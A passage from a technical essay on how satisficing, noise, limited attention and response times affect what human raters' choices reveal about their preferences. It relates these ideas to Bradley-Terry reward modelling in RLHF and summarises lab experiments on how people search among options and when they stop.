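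- a threshold for each menu, such that she accepts the options whose f reaches it. When a menu grows, its threshold may rise only if the new threshold is beyond everything on the original menu.

The rise from 6 to 8 breaks this restriction, because B was already on the menu and still meets the new threshold of 8. The restriction would allow the threshold to rise to 10 if an answer of quality 12 were added to B and C, because she would then reject both B and C.

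Say that x is linked to y if there is a menu from which she accepts x and rejects y. Without the restriction on thresholds, a utility function and a set of thresholds fit her choices if and only if these links contain no cycle. Her choices under both the rising and the falling threshold meet this condition, and in both cases B is linked to C but C is not linked to B. A utility function therefore still exists, but predicting her choices also requires a threshold for every menu. Recovering the utility function requires knowing everything she would have accepted, while rating software usually records only what she took.

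Tyson's assumption about perception fails when an extra option helps someone perceive a preference between the options they already had. In his example, a person must choose between a firing squad and electrocution. Adding dinner with the Queen at Buckingham Palace makes the decision easier, which is consistent with the assumption unless the dinner helps the person perceive a preference between the two executions. A third answer that alerts a rater to a mistake in one of the others would have that effect, so the theory does not cover this case.

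Whether thresholds rise or fall as the menu grows is an empirical question. In an experiment that Dean describes, they rose, which is the case that violates beta.

### If neither is known

If an observer knows neither the order in which a person saw the options nor her threshold for accepting one, satisficing can explain any choices she makes and so cannot be tested. The observer can suppose that every option was good enough and that she took the first one she saw. This explains even a cycle in which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

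*Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) makes the idea testable by limiting how far down her ranking a person may choose. A record of choices satisfies order-k rationality if a single ranking of the options places every choice among the top k on its menu. The analyst sets k in advance and can vary it by menu. If k is 1 everywhere, the person always takes the best option. Larger values allow more patterns of choice, so the smallest k that fits a record measures how far it departs from maximisation.

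Suppose k is 2 and the rater makes these choices from menus of three:

- C from {A, B, C}
- B from {A, B, D}
- A from {A, C, D}
- C from {B, C, D}

If these choices express strict preferences, no utility function fits them, because she takes C when A is available and A when C is available. Order-2 rationality requires only that each choice be better than at least one other answer on its menu. Barberà and colleagues test this by building a ranking from the bottom up. D goes at the bottom because she never takes it. A and B can go next because D is on the menu whenever she takes either of them. C can then go at the top because every menu from which she takes it includes an answer already in the ranking. All four answers can be ranked this way, so her choices satisfy order-2 rationality.

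More than one ranking can fit the same choices. Here this procedure puts C at the top, but the rater's true order of B, C, A, D fits just as well. Some sets of choices still fail the test. If she took A from {A, B, C}, B from {B, C, D}, C from {A, C, D} and D from {A, B, D}, no ranking would fit, because one of the four must be the worst, yet she took each of them from a menu where it had to be better than something else.

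Some records do settle a comparison. If k = 2 and she takes B from {A, B, C, E}, where E is a fifth answer, and C from {A, B, C, D}, then B and C must both be better than A. If A were better than B, then B would have to be better than C to be in the top two of the first menu. But then A and B would both be better than C, so C could not be in the top two of the second menu. The same argument with B and C swapped shows that C is better than A.

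Order-k rationality is of little use for studying the comparisons RLHF mostly relies on, because each offers only two answers. With two answers, the theory requires ordinary maximisation if k is 1 and permits any choice if k is 2. Testing for an intermediate amount of satisficing requires menus of more than two answers or some information about the order in which raters inspect the answers.

A person can choose one of her top k options without having a threshold, by considering only part of a menu and taking the best of what she considers. Barberà and colleagues show that, for a menu of n options, considering at least n − k + 1 of them is observationally equivalent to order-k rationality. If she considers that many, she misses at most k − 1 options, so at most k − 1 can be better than her choice. Conversely, any option in the top k is better than at least n − k others, and she would choose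 it if she considered only that option and those worse ones. A rater who reads three of four answers and picks the best can therefore produce the same record as one who takes the first answer she finds that is in the top two.

A mixture of the two rules is also equivalent when the observer does not know the order. Under this mixture, the rater reads the first n − k answers to gauge the standard, then takes the next one that beats them all. If none does, she goes back to the best of the first n − k. With four answers and k = 2, she reads two before she is willing to stop.

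These explanations differ in how much the rater has to know. To take the first answer that is in the top two, she must know what the menu contains before she has read it all. Barberà and colleagues think this is reasonable for an employer who knows the range of applicants but not which file belongs to whom. It is less plausible for a rater with four unread answers. Limited consideration doesn't require this knowledge. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, apply the top-k idea to games and note that a person who chooses this way may not know the rank of her choice and may wrongly believe it is the best.

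### Choosing from lists

Companies often know the order in which they presented answers, which is useful if raters may be satisficing. Rubinstein and Salant model choice from lists rather than menus, so B followed by C is a different problem from C followed by B. Their main condition, partition independence, applies when someone splits a list in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners in their original order. She must end up with the option she would have chosen from the whole list.

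The condition is equivalent to requiring that removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice. It also lets an analyst predict her choice from a long list using only her choices between pairs. The analyst takes her choice from the first two options, then her choice between that option and the third, and so on through the list.

To recover her preferences, the analyst looks at every pair in both orders. If she takes the same option both times, she strictly prefers it. If her choice changes with the order, the two are tied, and she breaks the tie in favour of whichever position she chose, first or last. Rubinstein and Salant prove that under partition independence these comparisons always form a complete and transitive ranking. For example, suppose she prefers x to y and y to z in both orders. From the list x, y, z she takes x, since y beats z and x beats y. Removing y does not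 change this, so she takes x from x, z. Reversing the list shows that she also takes x from z, x, so she strictly prefers x to z.

Partition independence therefore holds exactly when a person maximises a ranking that may contain ties and, within each tied group, always takes the first option or always takes the last. Satisficing with a fixed threshold is a special case. In the running example, B and C are tied at the top, followed by A and then D, and the rater takes whichever of B and C comes first. If the rater takes the last answer when none is good enough, A and D are also tied, and the rater takes whichever of them comes last.

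Rubinstein and Salant also consider an observer who sees the menus but not the order. If the person satisfies partition independence, the options she would choose from each menu under at least one order satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which combines alpha and beta. Conversely, any set of acceptable choices that satisfies the weak axiom could have come from someone whose choices from lists satisfy partition independence. So utility functions like min(u, τ) are not unique to satisficing.

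Some effects of order go beyond breaking ties. Suppose a rater starts with the first answer as her favourite and switches only if a new answer beats her favourite by more than 3.5 points. Given the list D, A, C, she keeps D over A, which is only 1 point better, then switches to C, which is 4 points better than D. If the software removes D, she starts with A and keeps it, because C is only 3 points better. Removing the worst answer, which she did not choose, has changed her choice from C to A.

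A threshold that depends on the length of the list also violates partition independence. With thresholds of 6 for pairs and 8 for longer lists, the rater takes B from the list C, B, A, but takes C when A is removed. Showing her each pair in both orders would suggest that B and C were tied, which would not predict her choice of B from the list of three.

### How much a rule requires someone to remember

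Salant asks how simple a choice rule can be without making choices depend on the order of the options. He models the decision maker as an automaton, a machine that reads options one at a time and has a fixed number of states. Its current state is all it remembers about the options so far. After reading an option, it either stops and chooses or continues, in the same state or a different one. If it reaches the end of the list, it must choose. A rule's complexity is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

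An automaton needs only one state to satisfice if it chooses the first good answer, or the last answer on the list when none is good, because it never has to store an earlier answer. Salant proves that the rules that a one-state automaton can carry out are exactly the rules of this kind.

If the rater can go back to the best answer so far, the running example requires two states, because she has to remember whether she has seen A, which she would take if nothing better turned up. D doesn't need its own state, because she would replace it with any other answer. Maximising quality requires three states, since she also has to remember whether she has seen C in case B never appears. She can stop when she sees B. In general, maximising over n possible options requires n − 1 states.

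Salant's first theorem is that any rule with fewer than n − 1 states shows order effects, even in lists of two. To see why, suppose a rule's choice from each pair doesn't depend on the order. When an automaton follows this rule, at most one option can make it stop immediately if seen first. If both x and y did, it would choose x from the list (x, y) and y from the list (y, x).

The automaton also cannot move to the same state after two different first options, x and y. Suppose the rule chooses x from that pair. After reading x first, the automaton must output x if y comes next and ends the list. But if it is in the same state after reading y first, it will also output x from the list (y, y), which does not contain x. So the automaton needs a separate state for every possible option, with at most one exception.

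The theorem makes utility maximisation the simplest rule that is free of order effects, but it does not imply that every complicated rule is free of them. A rule whose choices never depend on order, but which no ranking can explain, needs at least n states. A diner who switches from chicken to steak tartare when frog legs are on the menu follows such a rule. He has to remember which dishes he has seen and whether frog legs were among them.

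The number n counts the options that might appear, not those on a particular menu. If a rater could see any two of a thousand answers, she would need at least 999 states to be unaffected by their order. But Salant's automaton reads each option once and cannot look back, whereas a rater with two short answers on her screen can reread the first. The comparison is closer when the answers are so long that she has to rely on memory. Salant also acknowledges that counting states leaves out other kinds of effort, such as finding and reading the next option.

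His second theorem describes the best rule for someone with too few states to maximise. Under this rule she satisfices, but raises her threshold when she meets certain options that she can remember and fall back on. The theorem assumes that options arrive at random and that the list has the same chance of ending after each one.

Suppose each new answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, including answers she has already seen, and that the list has an even chance of ending each time. The average quality of her choice under different rules is then:

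| Rule | States | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first of B or C; otherwise the last answer | 1 | 6.50 |
| Take the first of B or C; otherwise the best answer seen | 2 | 6.52 |
| Take B at once; otherwise C if it appeared; otherwise the last answer | 2 | 6.63 |
| Take the best answer seen | 3 | 6.66 |

With one state, continuing is worth 6.5 on average, so C is good enough and A is not. With two states, the best rule uses the extra memory to record C rather than A. The rater's threshold is about 6.6 before she has seen C and rises to 7.8 afterwards, because she can then wait for B with C in reserve.

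The two rules with two states lose different information about quality. A rater who remembers A treats B and C as equals and takes whichever comes first, but ranks A above D. A rater who remembers C prefers B to C in either order, but takes whichever of A and D comes last. A utility function can represent what each rater would accept, with B and C tied at the top for the first rater and A and D tied at the bottom for the second.

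## Theory: limited thinking as noise or as cost

If a rater marks B over C on Monday and C over B on Thursday, no utility function fits both marks. The main defence of utility is that she has a fixed utility function but applies it with error. People often choose differently when they face the same two options again, and economists allow for this by adding a random term to utility. According to *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), this term could represent noise in how someone perceives the options, temporary changes in her tastes, or differences between people in a population. Only noise in perception is an error in the ordinary sense, and a rater whose tastes change may be right each time.

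### From random error to the Bradley-Terry model

In a random utility model, the rater perceives the utility of answer A as u(A) plus some noise and that of answer B as u(B) plus some other noise, and she marks whichever seems better. How often she marks A depends on the utility difference d = u(A) − u(B) and on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer right tail, gives the Bradley-Terry model.

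With Gumbel noise, the chance that a noise value falls below n is exp(−exp(−n)). If A's noise is n, then A looks better whenever B's noise is below n + d, which has chance exp(−exp(−n − d)). To get the overall chance of marking A, we average this over all values of n, weighting each by its density, exp(−n) × exp(−exp(−n)). Writing z for exp(−n) turns the average into

∫₀^∞ exp(−z(1 + exp(−d))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

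This is the Bradley-Terry formula. She marks A 50% of the time if the difference is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The derivation fixes the amount of noise, so the scores measure utility in units of noise. A rater who cared twice as much about every difference but made errors twice as large would mark A just as often.

The Bradley-Terry model can be tested on chains of comparisons. In this model, the odds that one option beats another are exp(d), where d is the difference in their utilities. These differences add along a chain, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, a win rate of about 84.5%. If A beats C only 75% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores fit all three rates, although an ordinary utility function still fits the majority choices.

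Normal noise would predict 85.3% instead. A company would need about 8,000 comparisons of A with C to tell the two predictions apart, even if it knew the other two rates exactly. So a large failure on this test probably has some cause other than the choice between these two curves. The amount of noise may differ between pairs, or raters may differ from each other, like the satisficing raters with different thresholds who chose B and C over A equally often but favoured B over C. Random error also produces occasional cycles, so experimenters who test transitivity need a model of noise to know how many to expect.

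### When two options are nearly the same

Luce derived the same model in 1959 without mentioning noise. His condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio between the chances of choosing two options to be the same in every menu that contains both. He showed that the chance of choosing x must then be exp(u(x)) divided by the sum of exp(u(y)) over every option y on the menu. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. The chain rule also follows. Suppose a rater facing answers A, B and C chooses A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, and B and C in the ratio 7 to 3. She then chooses A and C in the ratio 49 to 9, and the condition requires this ratio to hold when B is absent.

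Debreu objected to Luce's condition in 1960 with an example now known as the red bus and the blue bus. A traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus, and she does not care about colour. Luce's condition requires her to take each of the three a third of the time, so she would take the train less often because of a new bus that differs from the old one only in colour. She seems more likely to keep taking the train half the time and divide the other half between the buses.

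Near-duplicates also cause problems when raters compare only two answers at a time. Suppose B2 is answer B with one typing error corrected. A rater might choose B2 over B 95% of the time, yet find both about as good as a very different answer A, and so choose each over A about half the time. The chain rule would require the rater to choose B2 over A 95% of the time.

A random utility model can still fit these choices if the noise is correlated. Whatever makes the rater overrate B probably makes her overrate B2 too, so the errors cancel when she compares the two but not when she compares either with A. The example is therefore evidence against the independent noise assumed in deriving the Bradley-Terry model, but not against utility.

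### Attention as a cost

Random utility models usually take the noise as given, but a rater can reduce it by reading more carefully, and she has most reason to do so when a mistake would be costly. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the randomness in choice from the cost of attention. Their decision maker starts with beliefs about how good each option might be. Before choosing, she can investigate anything she likes, at a cost of λ for each unit by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which makes the cost roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she must ask. If she investigates in the best possible way, her chance of choosing option i is

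P(i) = w(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ w(j) exp(v(j)/λ),

where v(i) is the option's true value and the sum runs over the whole menu. The weight w(i) is how often she would choose i on average over all the situations that she thinks possible. If she cannot tell the options apart before investigating, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to Luce's. This gives the model a foundation that Gumbel noise lacks, since Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological reason why noise should have that shape.

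When information is free, the decision-maker always chooses the best option. As the cost of information, λ, rises, she relies more on what she believed beforehand. Doubling every option's value has the same effect as halving λ, because she investigates more when the options differ more in value.

For two answers, the log-odds of choosing A over B are ln(w(A)/w(B)) + (v(A) − v(B))/λ. Suppose a rater has found that long answers tend to be better, and her weights w are 0.7 for a long answer and 0.3 for a short one. If the two are equally good, she still picks the long one 70% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model scores the long answer 0.85 higher. Favouring length is sensible if longer answers are better on average, but an AI system trained on such scores can make its answers longer without improving them.

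Adding an option can change the odds of choosing one existing option over another, even though the decision maker's values stay the same. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example, which we can restate in terms of tax advice. A rater thinks there is a 75% chance that the government has abolished a tax relief, and λ is 0.5. Answer A tells the client to claim the relief, and is worth 1 if the relief still exists and 0 if not. Answer B hedges and is worth 0.5 either way. Finding out for certain would cost the rater 0.28. She could then choose A if the relief exists and B if it does not, for an average of 0.625, which is only 0.125 more than she gets by choosing B without checking. A partial check would also cost more than it gained, so she always chooses B.

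Answer C is now added to A and B. It reorganises the whole business on the assumption that the relief is gone, and is worth 2 if the relief is gone and −2 if it still exists. Taking C unchecked is worth 1 on average. Checking first raises the average to 1.75, which is enough to justify the effort. She now nearly always takes C if the relief is gone and A if it exists. Adding C has raised A's share of her choices from zero to about 25% and reduced B's from 100% to zero.

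No random utility model allows this, because in such a model an extra option can take choices away from A but cannot make A look better than B on an occasion when B would otherwise have looked better. In the earlier example, the diner learned something about the restaurant from the frog legs. Here the rater learns nothing about the relief from C, but C gives her a reason to find out. She has a utility function that stays the same across menus, but scores fitted to her choices from {A, B} would not predict her choices from {A, B, C}.

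Rational inattention also avoids Debreu's objection. If the traveller knows in advance that the two buses are equally good, she treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

The formula depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that under other measures, a rationally inattentive person with a given set of beliefs could have the same choice probabilities as any additive random utility model, which adds noise to fixed utilities. So if a company only sees choices made under the same beliefs, it may be unable to tell whether raters perceive the answers noisily or limit their attention to save effort.

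### Rational use of a limited mind

Resource-rational analysis, a research programme associated with the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, extends this reasoning from gathering information to thinking in general. The analyst lists the procedures that a person's mind could carry out, works out the average utility of each minus the cost of its time and effort, and predicts that the person uses the procedure with the highest result. Satisficing can be that procedure. In Dean's model of search, a threshold of 6 was best for a rater who found reading another answer as bad as losing 0.8 points of quality. An analyst who assumes that the rater's threshold is optimal can infer her reading cost from it. But the rater might instead have a reading cost of 0.2 and a threshold that is too low.

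*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to recover utilities from choices that seem inconsistent. In its hypothetical example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris over a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the menu also includes London without coffee, 40% choose London with coffee, up from 30%. The model assumes that people estimate each option's utility with error, but also compare the options attribute by attribute. A person who is unsure how good either London trip is still knows that the one with coffee is better, and this comparison gives her useful evidence. She combines the evidence as well as she can and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Her underlying preferences don't change when the third trip is added.

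De Peuter and colleagues tested the model on four sets of human choices. They compared it with the Bradley-Terry model, extended to larger menus, and with a model in which the weight on each attribute depends on the menu's average attributes but which doesn't explain why. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigned higher probabilities to the choices people made.

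| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Menu-dependent weights | Cognitive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 |

The model with cognitive limits beat Bradley-Terry on all four datasets, by 6% on hotels, 3% on properties and between 1% and 2% on the other two. The experimenters had designed the hotel and property menus to produce effects like the one in the London example. People compared the voting districts in pairs, as raters usually compare AI answers, and there the model with menu-dependent weights did better than the one with cognitive limits. The results support allowing for context, but only partly support cognitive limits as the explanation for its effects.

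### What slow choices reveal

Evidence-accumulation models describe how a choice unfolds over time. In the standard one, the drift-diffusion model, the rater keeps a running balance of evidence that starts at zero. The balance drifts at a rate v, equal to her utility for A minus her utility for B, while random noise pushes it up and down. She marks A when the balance reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that her chance of marking A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so this is the Bradley-Terry model again if we ignore how long she took.

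Raters choose more slowly when the difference between the answers is small. With b = 1 and a standard amount of noise, a difference of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of marking the better answer and an average time of 0.92 units. A difference of 2 raises the chance to 98% and cuts the average time to 0.48 units. The boundary, b, measures the rater's caution. If b rises to 2, a rater who sees a difference of 0.5 marks the better answer 88% of the time but takes more than three times as long.

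People spend the most time on choices where the least is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that it takes longer to discover that two options are nearly equal than to recognise a clear preference. The pattern is consistent with rational inattention, because a rater does not know that the difference is small until she has looked.

We can recover the utility difference from choices and response times together. The balance moves by v per unit of time on average, so its average final position is v times the average response time. This position is also b times the average choice, if we count A as 1 and B as −1. So v equals b times the average choice divided by the average response time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this kind of relation to adapt a reward model to people whose choices it was not trained on. The paper argues that this is not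 possible in general from choices alone.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which of two options has the higher average utility, unless we assume something about the noise. In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with one chance in 20 of paying 20. Her utility for an amount m is m to the power α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. She takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the lottery has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because the difference in utility tends to be larger when she prefers the lottery.

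That average depends on giving the sure payment a utility of 1 on every occasion. If we give winning 20 a utility of 1 every time instead, each choice stays the same but the average favours the sure payment, also by about 0.05. If she chooses more quickly when her preference is stronger, response times could show which scale is right. Her quickest choices would be for the lottery if the first scale is right, and for the sure payment if the second is.

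The main theorem in *Time Will Tell* needs only this assumption about speed and the assumption that a person picks whichever option looks better at the time. Suppose someone chooses between x and y many times, and for every possible time limit we count the choices she made within it. If she chose x at least as often as y within every limit, then x's average utility is at least as high as y's, whatever the shape of the noise.

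In the proof, each time limit corresponds to a number s, and she chooses within the limit exactly when the size of the difference on that occasion is greater than s. If x is never behind, then for every s, differences larger than s favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average difference therefore cannot favour y. In the lottery example, the theorem does not settle which option she prefers on the first scale, because the lottery leads among quick choices and the sure payment leads overall. On the second scale, the sure payment leads at every limit, so by the theorem she prefers it.

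Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test always finds the right preference if the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley-Terry model, or if a drift-diffusion process generates the choices. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, response times can predict choices between answers that nobody has compared. Suppose x and y each beat z more than half the time, and x does so more often. The analyst finds the response time by which y has won half of all its comparisons with z. The predicted rate at which x beats y is the share of all x's comparisons with z that x has won by that time.

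These methods require many choices between the same options, but a rater normally sees each pair only once. Echenique and colleagues solve this by pooling single choices from anonymous raters, each with her own utilities. They assume that all raters have the same boundary, estimate it from the response times, and give quick choices more weight. As the number of choices grows, their estimate approaches the raters' average utility difference, even when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. They tested the method on simulated choices and on an existing experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. They note that standard datasets of AI ratings do not record response times.

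Such methods would give misleading results for satisficing raters. When B and C are both good enough, the rater takes the first without reading the other. Her quick choices would then look like a strong preference for whichever answer always came first. A rater may also be slow because the answers are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time spent taking in the options, but the adjustment would have to vary with the answers' length.

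### One behaviour, many utilities

All these models assume something about how a utility function leads to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without such an assumption, we can infer nothing about utility from behaviour. They model a person as a reward function, which plays the role of utility, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

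Suppose a rater marks A over B, B over C and A over C, where A is the longest answer and C the shortest. All of these descriptions fit:

- Her utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and she marks the better answer.
- Her utilities are 1, 2 and 3, and she marks the worse answer.
- She values all three equally, and marks the longer answer.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A preference for simple explanations would not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the utilities and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. The program for a planner that ignores utility is about as long as a description of the behaviour itself, which is close to the minimum length for any explanation.

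They argue that a realistic description of a person is more complicated than these because it must specify her biases in detail. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They state this part as a conjecture because a proof would require a precise definition of a realistic description.

Knowing how someone decides can help an observer infer what they want. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money, and think from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided he knew what each step referred to.

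Response times also provide evidence about how someone decides, but they do not rule out reversed utilities. A rater who always marked the answer that looked worse to them, and was quicker when the gap was larger, would produce the same choices and times as a rater with the opposite utilities who always marked the answer that looked better.

### Assumptions that make utility recoverable

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the extra premises that an observer needs, because these premises define what counts as approximately rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people judge how strong others' preferences are by how long those others take to decide, including in bargaining.

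For raters, a natural starting point is that they mark the answer that looks better to them. What their marks reveal then depends on the assumption about error, as results from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show:

| Assumption about error | What many marks reveal |
|---|---|
| It averages zero | Nothing about which answer has the higher utility |
| It averages zero, and larger differences lead to quicker choices | Which answer in a pair has the higher utility, if one leads at every time limit |
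| It is symmetric | Which answer in any compared pair has the higher utility |
| It is symmetric, with the same shape for every pair | Also the order of two answers that raters compared only with a third |
| It follows the Bradley-Terry model | Also the differences in utility, in units of noise |

Assuming that people use their limited minds optimally could also narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann say this might work in principle but consider it extremely difficult in practice. It might require treating people's biases as optimal for their ancestors' environment, which assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

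None of the assumptions in the table separates utility from a consistent bias. Suppose a rater judges each answer by its true quality, plus one point for every 300 words, plus Gumbel noise. Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the log-odds add along every chain, but the scores measure quality plus length. To separate quality from length, a company needs other evidence, such as her verdicts after an afternoon reading the statutes, and must assume that those verdicts are closer to what she wants.

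### Raters with different error rates

The Bradley-Terry model usually assumes that all raters are equally prone to error. *Relatively Rational* (2024) drops this assumption and estimates each rater's reliability together with the utilities. Rater r chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(r) × (u(A) − u(B)))), where β(r) is the rater's reliability and a higher value means fewer errors.

Suppose a careful rater has a β of 2 and a hasty one has a β of 1. If two answers differ in utility by 1, the careful rater chooses the better one 88% of the time and the hasty rater 73%. If they differ by 0.5, the figures are 73% and 62%. The careful rater's log-odds are twice the hasty rater's on both pairs, so an analyst can recover the ratio of their βs, but not the βs themselves, because doubling every β and halving every utility would leave every choice probability the same.

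A company that ignored these differences between raters could misjudge the answers. If careful raters compared one set of answers and hasty raters another, equal differences in quality would look twice as large in the first set. Estimating each rater's reliability would correct this, provided some comparisons link the two groups. It could also expose a rater who had confused the two buttons, since her log-odds would have the opposite sign from everyone else's. If all the raters had confused the buttons, the company could not tell from their choices.

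The method assumes that raters have the same utilities. Otherwise, the rater who seems more careful might instead care more about the difference between the answers. If the ratio of the raters' log-odds changed from pair to pair, that would be evidence against the assumption, but checking this requires knowing who made each choice. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a proof that when raters' preferences differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different types of rater, and that the company would need rankings of three or more answers.

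Response times can separate some of these explanations. Suppose two raters both choose A over B 73% of the time, but one takes a minute on average and the other takes four. If the evidence is equally noisy for both, the drift-diffusion model implies that the slower rater has a boundary twice as high and a utility difference half as large. But she might instead have the same utility difference as the faster rater and evidence that is twice as noisy. We couldn't tell from her choices and response times whether she cared less about the difference or found it harder to see.

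## Laboratory experiments on how people search and stop

Final choices alone are weak evidence of satisficing, so some experimenters have also recorded how people search. One example is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which thresholds rose with the size of the menu. Dean ran it with Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin at New York University, and they published it in 2011.

Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, such as "seven plus three minus two". Menus contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, and each sum took three or seven operations to work out. The prizes averaged about $4, with a maximum of $35, and the students saw a graph of how likely each value was. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, explain that using money makes the utility function observable and the same for everyone. Students have to work out which sum is best, which the experimenter already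 knows.

In the standard task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best prize almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per choice. A second task, with 76 students and 1,066 menus, also recorded their provisional choices. Each student had two minutes and could change her selection as often as she liked. The computer then counted whatever she had selected at a random moment, unknown to her in advance, as her choice. This gave her a reason to always keep the best prize she had found selected.

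| Menu | Missed the best prize, standard task | Missed the best prize, provisional choices recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 simple sums | 7% | 11% |
| 20 simple sums | 22% | 26% |
| 40 simple sums | 29% | 38% |
| 10 complex sums | 24% | 47% |
| 20 complex sums | 56% | 59% |
| 40 complex sums | 65% | 81% |

Recording the search also changed it, because the computer was more likely to draw an early moment and students therefore gained less from searching longer. Averaged over the six kinds of menu, the failure rate was 34% in the standard task, 40% when Caplin and colleagues added only a two-minute limit, and 44% with the new payment rule.

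### Good comparisons, poor choices

If a student works out one sum at a time and remembers the best so far, every switch should be to a higher value. For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues set aside eight students whose switches were not clearly more orderly than random clicking. Among the other 68, 94% to 97% of switches fitted the pattern for simple sums and 82% to 86% for complex ones, and these shares did not fall as menus grew. Yet the same students ended up with the best prize in only 23% of the hardest menus.

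A utility function that counts dollars fits the students' switches well but many of their final choices badly. A student who settles for $8 when $15 was available has not revealed a preference for $8 if she never worked out that the other option was worth $15. When she switches from $8 to $15, she has almost certainly compared the two.

Eye tracking shows a similar pattern for options whose value is a matter of taste. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, had 41 hungry students rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then chose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice, and could later eat one of their choices. When shown 16 snacks, they looked at 5.5 on average. They chose the best snack they had seen 76% of the time from menus of 4 and 69% of the time from menus of 16. In *Uncovering the computational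 mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, another eye-tracking study of food choices, participants chose the best item they had seen 84% of the time, regardless of menu size.

Memory explains some of the failures. The students in Reutskaja's experiment chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time if they had looked at four others since. The layout also affected what they saw. They had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen before each menu of nine, and they chose the middle snack about 60% more often than average.

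### Unread sums or faulty arithmetic

The students choosing between sums might have read every one but miscalculated some. Caplin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a random error to the value of each sum and estimating how large the errors had to be to explain the final choices. When students chose among 40 simple sums, the standard deviation of the errors had to be $3.54, nearly as much as the average prize.

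Even with errors that large, the model predicted better choices than the students made. In simulations of the menus with 40 complex sums, it missed the best prize 44% of the time and lost $2.48 on average, while the students missed it 81% of the time and lost an average of $8.30. This is probably because an error of a few dollars rarely hides a prize far above the rest, but a student who never reads the sum misses the prize however large it is. The model also predicted more switches to worse sums than the students made.

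The effect of screen position is also evidence against full search with independent errors. About half the students searched mainly from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best prize was further down the screen. But with complex sums, about one switch in six was to a worse prize, so errors and incomplete search probably both contributed to poor choices.

### Is there a point at which people stop?

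Satisficing also requires a threshold at which the search stops. To estimate thresholds, Caplin and colleagues assumed that all students facing the same kind of menu had the same threshold, apart from random variation with a standard deviation of $1. When a student switched to a new sum, they counted her as having decided to keep searching after the previous one. They counted her as having stopped if she submitted her choice while a better sum was still on the menu.

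The estimated thresholds correctly classified 82% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple, and 78% to 81% when they were complex. Stopping at random would give 50%. Students who found a high prize first stopped quickly and those who switched most often took longest, which suggests that they were not searching for a fixed time.

Reutskaja and colleagues found no such sharp boundary. The chance that a student ended the search after seeing a snack rose gradually with the snack's rating and never passed 50%, even in the first two seconds, before time ran out. If the students had been satisficing, that chance should have jumped from about zero to 100% once they saw a good enough snack. Averaging over students with different thresholds would also produce a gradual rise, but does not easily explain why students so often kept looking after seeing a snack they had given the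 top rating.

The students also did not look at as many snacks as time allowed and then choose. The data fitted a hybrid rule better, in which the chance of stopping rises with both the time elapsed and the value of the best snack so far. This rule does not divide the options into good enough and not good enough, so more of the differences between good options affect the final choice. Looking at another snack took about a third of a second, while working out a sum took real effort. This may be why the students who did arithmetic stopped more decisively.

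### Thresholds that move

The estimated thresholds in Caplin's experiment, in dollars, were:

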